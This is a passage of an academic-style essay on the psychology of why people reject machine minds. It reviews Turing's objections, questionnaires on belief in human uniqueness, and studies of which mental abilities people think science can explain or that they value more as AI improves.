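Turing also described the "heads in the sand" objection. Some people think the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, so they hope machines cannot think. He suggested that most of us like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that this feeling accounts for the popularity of the religious argument. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do. This is the threat explanation, which psychologists tested using robots nearly seventy years later. Turing did not treat his explanation of the religious argument's popularity as a refutation, and he answered the argument separately.

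The motive behind a belief does not show whether the belief is true. Suppose a frightened man convinces himself that a lump on his neck is harmless. Fear caused his belief, but most such lumps are harmless, and only a test can show whether his is. Likewise, even if psychologists proved that every opponent of machine minds had a deep need to feel special, that would not show whether machines can have minds.

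The cause of a belief does matter when it would produce the belief regardless of the facts. The frightened man would have believed that the lump was harmless whatever it was, so his confidence gives his doctor no information. If people would feel that a robot lacks sympathy however it was built, their feeling is no evidence about robots either. This is a problem for the Chinese room argument, which depends partly on the reader's sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese. A reader who has that sense about every machine should trust it less. But the motives of someone who puts forward the Gödel argument make no difference, because anyone can check its steps.

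The same scrutiny applies to people who accept machine descriptions, although doubts about why they hold their view don't show that machines cannot have minds. Penrose complains that some of them believe in computation "with almost religious fervour" and become rude when someone challenges them. He says even his calmer critics assume that his argument must contain a mistake. People also see minds where there are none, as when they swear at a printer, and a company that sells a chatbot may profit if customers think the chatbot cares about them. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a professor's talk and a short writing task strongly affected people's opinions.

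Whether consciousness depends on metabolism is a question about biology, and Seth's pride has no bearing on it, even if a supporter of the threat explanation could also see wounded pride in his article. According to the abstract in Behavioral and Brain Sciences' *Call for Commentary Proposals*, he warns that if we equate our minds with machines too readily, "we underestimate ourselves".

It is harder to tell whether an argument made a person reject machine minds, since people also look for arguments to defend opinions they already hold. One test is to change the case so that the argument no longer applies. Someone who rejects machine minds because of Searle should accept that an artificial brain with the same causal powers as a human one has a mind, and someone who agrees with Seth should become less sure as a machine becomes more like a living thing. Someone who quotes Searle but also rejects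 the artificial brain must have some other reason.

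## Do the questionnaires measure belief in human uniqueness or the rejection itself?

Belief in a human essence could be one reason people reject machine minds. To test this, researchers have to measure the belief in a way that leaves open what a person thinks about machines. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the belief leads to the rejection or is the same rejection in other words.

Psychologists have built two questionnaires to measure belief in human uniqueness. The Belief in Human Essentialism Scale is mostly about humans, but its author used it in only one study of machines. Much more evidence about robots comes from the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale, but its statements are themselves about what robots can never have.

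### The Belief in Human Essentialism Scale

In *The Construction and Validation of the Belief in Human Essentialism Scale*, Sharp (2015) had 3,584 undergraduates at the University of Alberta rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The loadings below show how strongly the ratings of each statement relate to whatever the five have in common.

| Statement | Subject | Loading |
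|---|---|---|
| Human beings are unique | uniqueness | 0.76 |
| There is a certain essence in being human | essence | 0.71 |
| There is nothing special about being human (reversed) | exceptionalism | 0.59 |
| Human nature is something that cannot be imitated | imitation | 0.55 |
| There are core traits that define what it means to be human | essence | 0.51 |

The average score was 5.33, so most students leaned towards agreement. But the scale combines belief in an essence, belief in uniqueness and exceptionalism, which people can hold separately. The average correlation between two of the statements was only 0.38, so many students must have agreed with one statement but not another, and a total score doesn't show which. Some of the wording is also vague. A student who agrees that human beings are unique might be thinking that every species is unique, or that no two people are alike.

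Only the statement about imitation bears directly on machines. Anyone who agrees with it already believes that no robot could reproduce human nature. In a study of androids, it therefore partly measures the reaction that the scale is meant to predict. The other four statements don't have this problem, because a person could agree with all of them and still expect a computer to think.

Sharp compared students' scores with their other attitudes.

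| Other measure | Correlation with the scale |
|---|---|
| Belief in an afterlife | 0.32 |
| Feeling accepted by other people | 0.30 |
| Identifying as Canadian | 0.26 |
| Belief in creationism | 0.25 |
| Support for prostitution | −0.24 |
| Intrinsic religiosity (using religion as a guide to life) | 0.21 |
| Feeling similar to insects | −0.18 |
| Belief in evolution | −0.12 |
| Fear of insects | 0.05 |

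The religious measures matter most for separating the essence explanation from the dualist one. Belief in an afterlife shares about 10 percent of its variance with the scale, and that may be too high, because one of the afterlife items also uses the word "essence". Many students who doubted that they would survive death must therefore still have believed in something like a human essence. This suggests that researchers should be able to find enough people who believe in a human essence but think the mind is wholly physical, the group they need to test the essence explanation.

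Belief in evolution shares little more than 1 percent of its variance with belief in human uniqueness. Sharp had expected a stronger link, but points out that a person can accept that humans and animals have common ancestors and still think the two now differ in kind.

Identifying as Canadian correlated with the scale about as strongly as creationism did, which is more surprising. Some students may agree with any positive statement, but that would not explain why high scorers were less likely to agree that prostitution should be legal. The scale may partly measure warm feelings about the groups a person belongs to, including humanity. That would make it closer to a measure of human exceptionalism than its name suggests.

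### The creepy android

Sharp then tested whether the scale predicts reactions to an android. Students completed the scale at the start of term. Later, 99 of them came to a laboratory for what they believed was a study of personality and memory, and he kept 92 for the analysis. Each read an article about either a woman who designs cleaning robots, an android called R25 that looked human but worked mechanically, or an android called Eve that could take part in many human social interactions. All three articles had the same two photographs of an android, and nobody who read about the woman noticed that the photographs did not show a human.

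Students rated how creepy the woman or android was on a seven-point scale. The average was 1.87 for the researcher, 4.28 for R25 and 3.97 for Eve. Since the pictures were identical, the difference must come from what students believed they were looking at.

The gap depended on their earlier answers. Students who scored one standard deviation above average on the scale rated R25 3.60 points creepier than the researcher and Eve 3.36 points creepier. Neither gap was statistically significant among those one standard deviation below average, but these students may still have seen a difference. The statistical model, which assumes a straight line, puts their gaps at about 1.2 points for R25 and 0.8 for Eve. Each comparison involved only about 60 students, too few to distinguish gaps of that size from chance.

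The students filled in the scale well before they read about an android, so they are unlikely to have adjusted one set of answers to match the other. But the study measured creepiness with a single word, and a creepiness rating does not show whether high scorers deny minds to machines. The result therefore fits both the essence and threat explanations.

Eve was also no creepier than R25, which is odd because her social abilities come closer to what people see as central to being human. Sharp suspects that some students did not believe an android like Eve could exist. A simple check would be to leave out the statement about imitation and see whether the other four still predict creepiness.

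In a further study, unrelated to machines, Sharp gave 89 students one of two accounts of the same assault. In one the attacker "roared" and "scurried" away, and in the other he shouted and ran. Earlier researchers had found that animal language led people to choose harsher punishments, and Sharp expected this effect to be stronger among people who believed in a human essence. However, the wording did not significantly change the punishments students suggested, whatever their score on the scale. It also had little effect on how human the attacker seemed to them. The study therefore could not properly test whether the belief makes a difference.

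### The Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale

Giger and colleagues tested their scale in seven studies with a total of 1,044 Portuguese participants. Every statement on the scale begins "Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot will", followed by "never" or "always". The first two studies tested the statements themselves, which participants rated from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree).

| A robot will... | Average, 204 people | Average, 330 people |
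|---|---|---|
| never be considered a human being | 6.58 | 5.80 |
| never feel the same emotions as a human being | 5.88 | 5.33 |
| always be a mechanical imitation of the human being | 5.78 | 5.44 |
| never have consciousness | 5.25 | 4.99 |
| never have morality | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| never use language in the same way as a human being | 4.48 | 4.26 |

The opening phrase helps separate people who think machines will never have minds from people who think they don't have them yet. Someone who doubts machine minds only because today's robots are crude should disagree with the statements, while someone who thinks machines lack a human essence should agree.

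After the second study, Giger and colleagues dropped the statement that a robot will never be considered a human being. It overlapped too closely with the statements about emotions and imitation, and the remaining five fitted a single underlying belief better. The decision was statistically reasonable, but it removed the only statement about who belongs to the category "human", which is what the essence explanation is about. Four of the remaining statements deny robots a particular ability or quality, and the fifth calls them imitations.

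The statement about language is dated. Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, trace the scale to work by Nuno Piçarra in 2014, and Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues (2015) published all six statements in *Polish Version of the Negative Attitude Toward Robots Scale (NARS-PL)*, seven years before ChatGPT appeared. Even in the Portuguese studies, participants disagreed with each other about language more than about anything else on the scale. Someone who now talks to a chatbot every day might reject that statement and still be sure that no robot will ever be conscious. Her score would fall although her opinion about machine minds had not changed. Łukasik, Maj and colleagues recently used the scale with Polish samples in *Psychological Predictors of Public Attitudes Toward Social Robots*, and comparing these participants'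 scores with those from before chatbots could be misleading.

The other five Portuguese studies compared scores on the five-statement version with other attitudes. These are the main results.

| Other measure | Participants | Correlation with the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitude to robots with human traits | 187 | 0.50 |
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots | 187 | 0.34 |
| Interest in science fiction | 187 | −0.26 |
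| Religiosity | 187 | 0.18 |
| Seeing warmth in a robot | 100 | −0.34 |
| Seeing competence in a robot | 100 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Tendency to take other people's perspective | 100 | 0.31 |
| Thinking it ethical to develop humanlike robots | 63 | −0.39 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. The correlation of 0.50 for attitudes to robots with human traits means that the two sets of answers share 25 percent of their variance, leaving 75 percent unexplained. The correlation of 0.18 for religiosity leaves about 97 percent unexplained.

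In the study of warmth and competence, participants watched a video of either Snackbot, a wheeled robot that carries a tray, or Actroid, an android that looks like a woman. High scorers saw less warmth in the robot but not significantly less competence. That would fit Haslam's finding that people deny robots emotion more readily than reasoning. But the correlation with competence narrowly missed significance, and its difference from the correlation with warmth could be due to chance. In their summary, Giger and colleagues list lower ratings of competence among their findings, although their own test does not support this.

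Another 60 people watched the same videos and reported their feelings. Among those who saw Actroid, high scorers felt more fear, disgust and similar emotions, with a correlation of 0.49. Among those who saw Snackbot, the correlation was 0.15 and not significant. Sharp's results with androids are consistent with this, but only 30 people saw each robot here, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

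Giger and colleagues had predicted the link with perspective taking. They argue that people imagine other minds by starting from their own experience, which helps little with a robot. People who often do this should find it harder to imagine what being a robot is like. Berent similarly found that people who were better at working out what others believe were slightly stronger dualists. If this account is right, some people may deny minds to robots because of how they normally understand other people, even if they have no theory of what makes humans special.

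None of the samples was representative. In most of the Portuguese studies, people filled in an online survey and passed it on to friends. Women outnumbered men in all seven studies, and most participants were students in five. Sharp's participants were also students, with a median age of 19. The averages therefore do not show how common these beliefs are in Canada or Portugal.

### How much of the link is built in

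A person who agrees that a robot will never have consciousness has rejected the claim that a machine could have a mind. Belief in human uniqueness might explain that rejection, so researchers can't also use agreement with the statement as evidence of the belief. That would be like measuring distrust of doctors by asking people whether they would ever accept a vaccine, then reporting that people who distrust doctors tend to refuse vaccines.

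The scale can also misclassify individuals. Marta, the veterinary nurse, thinks minds depend on brain chemistry, so she would agree that a robot run by a computer will never be conscious or feel human emotions. She would score high on belief in human uniqueness even though she thinks the dogs she treats are conscious. Someone who believes God made humans unlike anything else but could also give a robot a soul might score low. Even a person who expects robots to have rich emotional lives could agree that they will never feel the *same* emotions as humans.

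The problem is less severe when researchers use the scale to predict whether people like robots. Pochwatko and colleagues print the items that measure negative attitudes to robots with human traits, including "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions" and one about making friends with such robots. These items measure how a person would feel if robots had emotions, not whether she thinks they ever will. Someone could consistently say that robots will never have emotions and that she would be delighted if they did. But the two questionnaires still overlap considerably in subject, and a person who is certain that robots can't feel may find it hard to imagine being comforted by one that does.

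Other items on the attitude questionnaire are only about dealing with robots, such as feeling nervous when standing in front of one. If the overlap in wording produced most of the link, the scale should predict answers to these items much less well than answers to the overlapping ones. Three samples allow this comparison.

| Sample | Correlation with negative attitude to robots with human traits | Correlation with negative attitude to interacting with robots |
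|---|---|---|
| 187 people in Portugal | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 164 people in Poland, none of them robotics professionals | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 332 people in Poland | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The Portuguese sample shows the difference that the criticism predicts, but the difference almost disappears in the largest sample, which Juranek and Pochwatko recruited. So the shared subject of robots with emotions probably explains only part of the link, and people who think robots can never have minds do seem less willing to deal with robots.

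Among the same 332 people in the Polish data, the correlation between the scale and a favourable attitude to artificial intelligence, rather than to robots, was only −0.27, or about 7 percent of the variance. Juranek and Pochwatko suggest that this is because AI is a vaguer idea than a humanoid robot and does not compete with people in appearance. Another explanation may be that some people dislike robots in particular and answer any question about them negatively. The quality of the data is also a worry. On one recruitment website, 42 percent of respondents failed a simple attention check. The researchers excluded them, but the average time for more than 50 questions was still under seven minutes.

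### The case for the scale

Giger and colleagues could reply that the scale's questions about robots measure exactly what they intended, because they define the belief as a person's tendency to deny robots the traditional marks of humanity. They chose emotion, language, consciousness and morality because philosophers and psychologists have long treated these as such marks.

They also tested whether the scale is just another measure of attitudes to robots. They estimated how closely each questionnaire's items reflect a single underlying attitude, and got 0.78 for their scale and 0.68 for the questionnaire on attitudes to robots with human traits. Both figures are higher than the correlation of 0.50 between the two questionnaires, so the items within each questionnaire have more in common with one another than with the items in the other.

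This is good evidence that denying minds to robots is different from disliking them. Someone can be sure that a dishwasher has no mind and still be glad to own one. But the test does not show that denying minds to robots is the same as believing that humans are unique, because the researchers did not measure that belief separately. Pochwatko and colleagues say that the scale concerns the belief that humans share a deep natural essence, but people can agree with the scale's statements without holding that belief.

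A later paper, *Intention to Work with Social Robots* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes belief in human uniqueness from identity threat. The researchers describe the belief as a lasting tendency that people have before they meet any particular robot. They treat it as a cause of attitudes to robots, which in turn affect whether people would work with one. Among 117 participants, most of them Brazilian, the belief correlated at 0.54 with negative attitudes to robots with human traits.

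That figure cannot show which came first, since participants completed both questionnaires in one sitting. Dislike might also lead people to deny that robots have minds. The mine experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that such judgements can depend on what suits the person making them.

The scale is more useful as a measure of the rejection itself. Most of its statements deny machines, including all future robots, some part of a mind. On this reading, the scale's weak link with religiosity suggests that religious belief accounts for little of the rejection, at least among Portuguese volunteers who were not very religious on average. The link with science fiction also makes sense, because enjoying stories about thinking machines may make such machines seem plausible, or people who already find them plausible may enjoy the stories more.

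### A scale that would avoid the problem

A better questionnaire would be about humans and not mention machines, copies or imitation. It would also separately score the attitudes that Sharp's scale combines. For belief in a human essence, participants could rate the statement that all people share something deep down that makes them human, even if nobody can say what it is. For belief in human uniqueness, they could rate the statement that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind and not just in degree, and for exceptionalism, the statement that humans matter more than any other living thing. Half the statements should deny these beliefs, so that people who agree with everything don't get high scores.

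People can believe in an essence without being able to describe it, so researchers should also use indirect tasks, like the ones for children that Gelman collects. For example, adults could read about a woman whose body and memories doctors replace piece by piece, then say when, if ever, she stops being human. Someone who answers that the woman never stops being human may believe in an essence that survives any change.

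Participants should answer questions about machines on a different day, as Sharp's students did. These questions should separate the computation, explanation and machine-mind claims, and distinguish feeling from reasoning. They should also cover robot animals, to show whether a person's doubts concern humans in particular.

With these measures, Marta could score low on human uniqueness and high on rejection of machine minds, a combination that the Portuguese scale cannot record. If many people were like her, the link between the two attitudes would be weak. If the link stayed strong when the questions about humans no longer mentioned robots, researchers would have much better evidence that the two attitudes really go together. They would still need an experiment that changed the belief to find out whether it causes the rejection.

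## Which mental abilities people think science cannot explain

The Portuguese scale measures belief in human uniqueness with questions about robots, so it cannot show whether that belief leads people to reject machine descriptions. Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked only about human abilities, to learn why people accept scientific explanations of some parts of the mind but resist explanations of others. In 1975 the American senator William Proxmire gave the psychologist Elaine Hatfield a mocking "Golden Fleece Award" for spending taxpayers' money on research into love. A clergyman asked, "Who granted these 'scientists' the ability to see into men's minds and hearts?" In Sinai and Synapses' *Is Some Science Off Limits?*, one of the two researchers recalls that she met similar reactions when she worked in a laboratory that studied morality, while her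 friends who studied vision and memory did not.

This research is about the explanation claim, that science can fully explain the mind. It comes closer than the robot studies to testing whether people reject scientific explanations of the abilities they see as special to humans.

### Forty-six abilities and experiences

In the first study, 317 people recruited online considered 46 abilities and experiences, including falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. They rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that science "could one day fully explain" each one and that this idea made them uncomfortable. Each participant then rated all 46 on one of six features, so about 50 people judged each feature.

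Gottlieb and Lombrozo averaged the ratings for each ability and used the six features together to predict the answers about science. A negative weight means that the more an ability had that feature, the less people thought science could explain it, or the less comfortable they were with science explaining it.

| Feature of the ability | Weight for belief that science could explain it | Weight for comfort with the idea |
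|---|---|---|
| only the person having the experience can know it | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| people have conscious will over it | −0.37 | −0.23 |
| it is unique to humans | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| it indicates abnormal functioning | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| it is important for identity | 0.18 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| it is complex | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

People tended to doubt that science could explain abilities they saw as uniquely human, but the privacy of the experience mattered nearly three times as much.

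How complex participants rated an ability made almost no difference to whether they thought science could explain it. Their doubts therefore do not seem to come from the reasonable worry that scientists may never finish explaining something with many interacting parts. However, participants also tended to rate the abilities they saw as complex as abnormal, with a correlation of 0.51, so when they rated complexity they may have been thinking of disorders that are hard to treat rather than of intricate mechanisms.

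### Appreciating music and being forgetful

Gottlieb and Lombrozo illustrate the effect of human specialness by contrasting the appreciation of music with forgetfulness. A woman moved by a cello suite may feel that this response is one of the best things about being human. She is unlikely to feel that way about forgetting where she left her keys, and she may have seen her dog forget things too. Based on these studies, she will probably find it easier to believe that science could fully explain why she loses her keys than why the music moves her.

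Her forgetfulness and her experience of the cello also differ in other ways. Her friends can see that she has missed an appointment, but they cannot hear the cello as she does. Forgetfulness can also be a sign that something is wrong, and participants thought science was better at explaining abnormal functioning. Comparing only these two cannot show which difference matters, so the researchers needed to include many abilities.

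### Abilities that are unique and abilities that make humans exceptional

People who call an ability unique to humans may mean only that animals lack it, or also that it makes humans special. Gottlieb and Lombrozo measured these two beliefs separately in a study of 122 people. Some rated whether "only humans" have each of the 46 abilities, and others rated whether each ability is "part of what makes humans exceptional".

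| | Only humans can do it | It makes humans exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with belief that science could explain it | −0.54 | −0.79 |
| Weight when both features are considered | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.71 |
| Correlation with comfort | −0.29 | −0.70 |
| Weight when both features are considered | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.74 |

The belief that an ability is unique to humans and the belief that it makes humans exceptional each predicted doubt that science could explain it. When the researchers considered the two beliefs together, exceptionalism kept most of its predictive power, but uniqueness lost most of its own. Only humans fill in tax returns, for example, but hardly anyone would call this part of what makes humans exceptional. Someone may also think that compassion makes humans exceptional and still accept that chimpanzees have some of it. The results suggest that people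 would resist a scientific explanation of compassion more than one of filling in tax returns.

Uniqueness may still make a difference. Its weight for belief in a scientific explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, and a test that combined belief and comfort did find an effect. But uniqueness clearly mattered much less than exceptionalism, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that people reject scientific accounts simply because they think humans differ in kind from everything else.

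Another of the studies suggests that "exceptional" is not just another word for "good". To test whether the effect of abnormal functioning came from abilities being rare or from their being bad, Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked 125 people either whether most people have each ability or whether it is good to have it. Goodness correlated at only −0.27 with belief that science could explain the ability, much weaker than the −0.79 for exceptionalism.

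They then doubled the list to 92 abilities and repeated the research with 317 people online and 299 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. These are the weights for the belief that science could explain an ability.

| Feature of the ability | Online participants | Berkeley students |
|---|---|---|
| only the person can know that he or she is experiencing it | −0.35 | −0.53 |
| the person can know it by examining his or her own feelings | −0.27 | −0.16 |
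| it makes humans exceptional | −0.43 | −0.34 |
| people have conscious will over it | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| it is good to be able to do it | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Exceptionalism predicted doubt in both groups, even among abilities that people thought equally good and equally private. Goodness now had a positive weight, which surprised the researchers. This may be because many good abilities that are neither private nor exceptional, such as recognising faces, are everyday skills that people are happy to let scientists explain.

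The Berkeley students had taken four psychology courses on average, and those who had taken more were no more likely to think that science could explain the mind (r = −0.02). But the number of courses may be a poor measure of what a student has learned. *Learning psychology changes deep-rooted beliefs about the nature of psychological phenomena* compares 315 psychology students in different years of study with 62 other people of similar age. Students with more years of training were more likely to think that science can explain mental phenomena and that these come from the brain, but only if they had learned more psychology from it. Learning may have changed their minds, or students who already trusted the science may have learned more of it.

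### Differences between abilities and differences between people

All these weights and correlations describe differences between abilities, not between people. If everyone rated music two points higher than forgetfulness on exceptionalism, and two points lower on whether science could explain it, the two ratings would be perfectly related across the abilities. But since everyone gave the same answers, belief in human exceptionalism could not explain why some people reject scientific accounts and others accept them.

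Gottlieb and Lombrozo have made their data public, and each participant rated both the reach of science and one feature of the mental abilities, so someone could check whether the people who see the abilities as most exceptional also doubt science the most. But only about 60 people rated exceptionalism in each study that asked about it, and they always answered the questions about science first. A person who has just said that science will never explain love may be more willing to call love exceptional, to be consistent.

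In *Can we explain the human mind and experience?*, Gottlieb (2018) asked 471 people to rate 48 statements about souls, science, free will and the brain, then looked for groups of statements that people answered in similar ways. Statements about the limits of science formed one group, statements about souls and the afterlife formed another, and statements about whether the mind is the same as the brain formed a third. This suggests that a person can doubt that science will ever explain the mind without believing in a soul.

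Gottlieb's statistical method looks for groups of statements that are uncorrelated with each other, so it may make these beliefs look more separate than they are. The group about science also mixes two attitudes. It includes statements that science cannot fully explain the mind, and a statement that explaining everything that makes us human in scientific terms lessens the value of life. A person could agree with the last statement while fearing that science will succeed.

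In a further sample of 150 people, those who saw stricter limits to science were more opposed to practices such as cloning and abortion. The link shrank from 0.42 to 0.17 when Gottlieb controlled for belief in God and political conservatism, so doubts about science probably do not just reflect religious belief.

Some abilities made people more hesitant than others, but the typical participant in the 2018 studies leaned towards accepting that science could one day explain the mind. Across the 92 abilities, average agreement that science could do so was 4.76 for the online participants and 4.83 for the students, above the midpoint of 4. Average discomfort was about 2.2 and 2.5 on the same scale.

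It is also weak evidence about the computation claim. Marta, the veterinary nurse, would agree that science could explain all 92 abilities, because she thinks the brain produces them by chemistry, but she would still deny that any of them is a computation.

*Lay perceptions of psychology* comes closer to the question of computation by comparing three kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation of why a man calls his sister might mention that he misses her. A functional explanation would describe the role that missing someone plays in the mind, and an implementational one would describe what happens in his brain. In one of the two studies, participants thought intentional explanations suited experiences with a strong inner feel, such as love, while implementational explanations suited abilities without one. Functional explanations are the closest of the three to computational ones, but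 someone can accept a functional explanation of the mind without thinking it computes, just as they can accept that the stomach has a function without thinking it computes.

### Explanations of the brain and belief in the soul

In *Neuroscience and the soul*, Preston, Ritter and Hepler (2013) ran two experiments on how reading about brain research affects belief in the soul. Belief fell when the research offered strong mechanistic explanations of the mind, and rose when the researchers stressed what neuroscience had not explained. Preston and colleagues suggest that people treat the brain and the soul as rival explanations, turning to one when the other seems weaker.

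According to Gottlieb, people who read neuroscientific explanations of experiences such as romantic love reported less belief in the soul than people who read psychological ones. Both kinds of explanation were scientific, so belief in the soul seems to conflict with explanations based on the brain in particular, not with science in general.

These experiments by Preston and colleagues raise the possibility that some people believe in a soul partly because they have heard that science cannot explain the mind. This would reverse the cause and effect that the dualist explanation supposes. The influence could also run both ways. Someone who believes in souls might pay more attention to the failures of neuroscience, which might then strengthen the belief. However, the experiments concerned souls and did not test whether mechanistic explanations also weaken the belief that humans are unique.

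Tsukimoto and Kuwabara (2025), in *Neuroscientific explanations and belief in the soul*, looked for the same pattern in Japan. They describe the earlier measure as a dilemma in which participants could choose to preserve the soul. People who doubt that souls exist might still save theirs just in case, so these choices may not measure only belief. In Japan, people who already thought that the brain influences the mind more than the soul does were more likely to preserve the body after reading neuroscientific information. This only partly supports the original finding, because the information moved people in a direction they already favoured.

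People do not always see a brain-based explanation of a belief as a threat to it. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, told 173 Americans about Michael, whose brain scan shows activity in a certain region when he expresses a belief, such as that God exists. Some participants read only that the region is associated with religious beliefs. This association is not evidence for or against God's existence, but participants tended to think it should make Michael more confident in his belief. In later experiments, brain-based explanations had this effect when they described a mechanism working normally, but not when they described one working abnormally.

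The two sets of results are compatible because Plunkett and colleagues asked whether a belief is true, while Preston and colleagues asked about the soul. A Christian could think that God gave people brains able to recognise God, and so welcome the discovery of the brain region involved, but might be less pleased to read that the brain does everything they had attributed to their soul.

### Private experience, the soul and pride in being human

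The dualist explanation fits these findings better than the other three, mainly because privacy predicts doubt so strongly. But it assumes that people think private experiences belong to something non-physical, and privacy alone is not evidence that they do. Only the person with a headache can feel it, yet most people still expect doctors to explain it.

Cruz and Mata (2026), in *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, found that people were more inclined to attribute an ability to the soul, rather than the brain, if it had a strong inner feel. People also thought science could better explain the abilities they attributed to the brain. Cruz and Mata found this second result in an experiment as well as in correlations, which makes it the best evidence that attributing an ability to the soul causes people to doubt a scientific account of it.

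Cruz and Mata also compared quick answers with slow ones. Quick answers leaned more towards the soul, and slow ones towards the brain, for experiences such as falling in love but not for abilities such as reading a map. They conclude that people are intuitive dualists who partly correct themselves when they have time to think. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded from beliefs about death that people are materialists by default. Everyday language may explain some of the quick answers. People speak of soulmates and of music that touches the soul, and someone in a hurry might repeat a familiar phrase without believing that love is non-physical.

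Cruz (2021), in *Intuitive dualism and lay beliefs about science*, describes research by Mata and colleagues in which people thought science was better able to explain other people's minds than their own, especially for private experiences. This difference is hard to explain by any belief about humans in general. If a man doubted that science could explain love because he believed humans have a special essence, he should be just as doubtful about his neighbour's love for her husband as about his own love for his wife. The difference makes sense if his doubts come from knowing his own experience directly, since he cannot know hers that way.

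That may also be a good reason for doubt. Gottlieb's dissertation opens with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Many philosophers think Mary would learn something new when she first saw a blue sky, and a participant who doubts that science could fully explain falling in love may be reasoning the same way. Gottlieb and Lombrozo examined private experience more closely with 218 people. Ratings of the statement that only the person can know the experience predicted doubt better than ratings of the statement that there is a feeling of what it is like. This is at most weak evidence against the philosophical reading, even though Mary's case depends on what seeing colour is like, because the two sets of ratings correlated at more than 0.70 and such similar measures are hard to tell apart.

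The threat explanation best accounts for the role of exceptionalism. People who take pride in an ability may not want scientists to reduce it to a mechanism. The abilities that people thought science could not explain were nearly always those they felt uncomfortable about science explaining (r = 0.92 in the first study). Gottlieb and Lombrozo note that this correlation could have several causes. People may persuade themselves that science cannot explain what they don't want it to explain, as the threat explanation requires, or they may be comfortable with explanations they already expect to succeed.

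Other evidence indicates that people judge scientific explanations by whether they like the result. Plunkett and colleagues found that people were more sceptical of an explanation that traced beliefs to abnormal functioning when they held those beliefs, and less sceptical when they opposed them. These people were protecting their own opinions rather than human distinctiveness.

The essence explanation gains the least support, since belief in a human essence gives people no particular reason to reject the explanation claim. Its defenders could reply that people who call an ability part of what makes humans exceptional mean that it belongs to the human essence. To test this, researchers could ask one group whether each ability is part of a deep nature that all humans share, and another whether it makes humans better than other animals. If answers to the first question predicted doubt as well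 as answers to the second, pride would no longer be the obvious reason for the effect of exceptionalism.

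## Whether people's idea of the human essence changes as machines improve

People's beliefs about which abilities make humans special may depend on what machines can do at the time. A man who thought in 2015 that language set humans apart has since seen chatbots write fluent letters. He could decide that chatbots don't really use language, that something else had always set humans apart, or that humans are less unusual than he had supposed.

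### What the explanations predict

News about chatbots should leave people who believe in a human essence as sure as before that humans have something machines lack, since they think a fluent machine has only copied what the essence produces. They may still change their minds about what machines lack, because people can believe in an essence without knowing what it contains. For example, people who learned that whales are mammals didn't stop thinking that whales have a nature of their own.

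The dualist explanation also predicts little change, since a better computer is no less physical than a worse one.

The threat explanation predicts that people will react more as machines improve. Social identity theorists describe a response called social creativity, in which a group that is losing one comparison starts to care about another. For example, a school whose football team keeps losing may take more pride in its choir. People who felt threatened by AI would rate the abilities machines lack as more important to being human, and might also rate those machines have acquired as less important.

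If people have reasons for rejecting machine minds, their response to better machines should depend on those reasons. Marta, the veterinary nurse who thinks minds depend on brain chemistry, has no reason to change her mind, because chatbots, like calculators, have no brain chemistry. But someone who doubted machine minds only because the machines he had seen were crude should become less doubtful. He should stop calling language uniquely human, though he can still think it just as essential to being human, in the way that breathing is essential to human life even though other animals breathe.

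### Whether people value what machines lack

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, became interested in the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, reports that they noticed people becoming defensive and changing the subject to what AI could not yet do. Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) describes five studies with 5,111 participants.

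They first drew up a list of 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| using logic | feeling love |
| using language | having a sense of humor |
| communicating | having relationships |
| remembering things | holding beliefs |
| forecasting the future | having desires |
| recognizing faces | being moral |
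| doing computations | having a personality |
| implementing rules | having culture |
| detecting sounds | being spiritual |
| sensing temperatures | feeling happy |

Participants rated humans as more capable on all 20 attributes, even doing computations. But the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, so participants broadly agreed with how the researchers had sorted the list.

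In an experiment with about 800 other people, half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. They all then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. An experiment with 400 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so small changes of opinion could have produced this result.

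In further experiments, Santoro and Monin tested whether the effect came from thinking about any humanlike thing, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also found that telling people AI was improving had the same effect as the article.

The researchers had expected participants to play down the shared attributes as well, but people who read about AI rated logic and language as no less essential to being human than people who read about trees did. This is surprising because AI researchers already used the phrase "AI effect" for the habit of dismissing whatever a machine has just learned to do. According to Simmons, Monin had heard people respond to each advance by saying that it was "just mimicry and pattern matching". The participants may have thought this about the machines, but they did not conclude that logic matters less in people.

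Earlier experiments in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) gave a similar result. People who had been led to compare humans with machines placed more value on attributes such as emotional responsiveness, but their ratings of the attributes on which machines were catching up did not change.

These results fit half of what the threat explanation predicts, but people could give the same answers without feeling threatened. Someone asked what Norway is like will probably mention mountains after reading about Denmark, but might mention the sea after reading about Switzerland. Similarly, Haslam and his colleagues found that people distinguish humans from robots mainly by emotion, so an article about AI may bring that comparison to mind.

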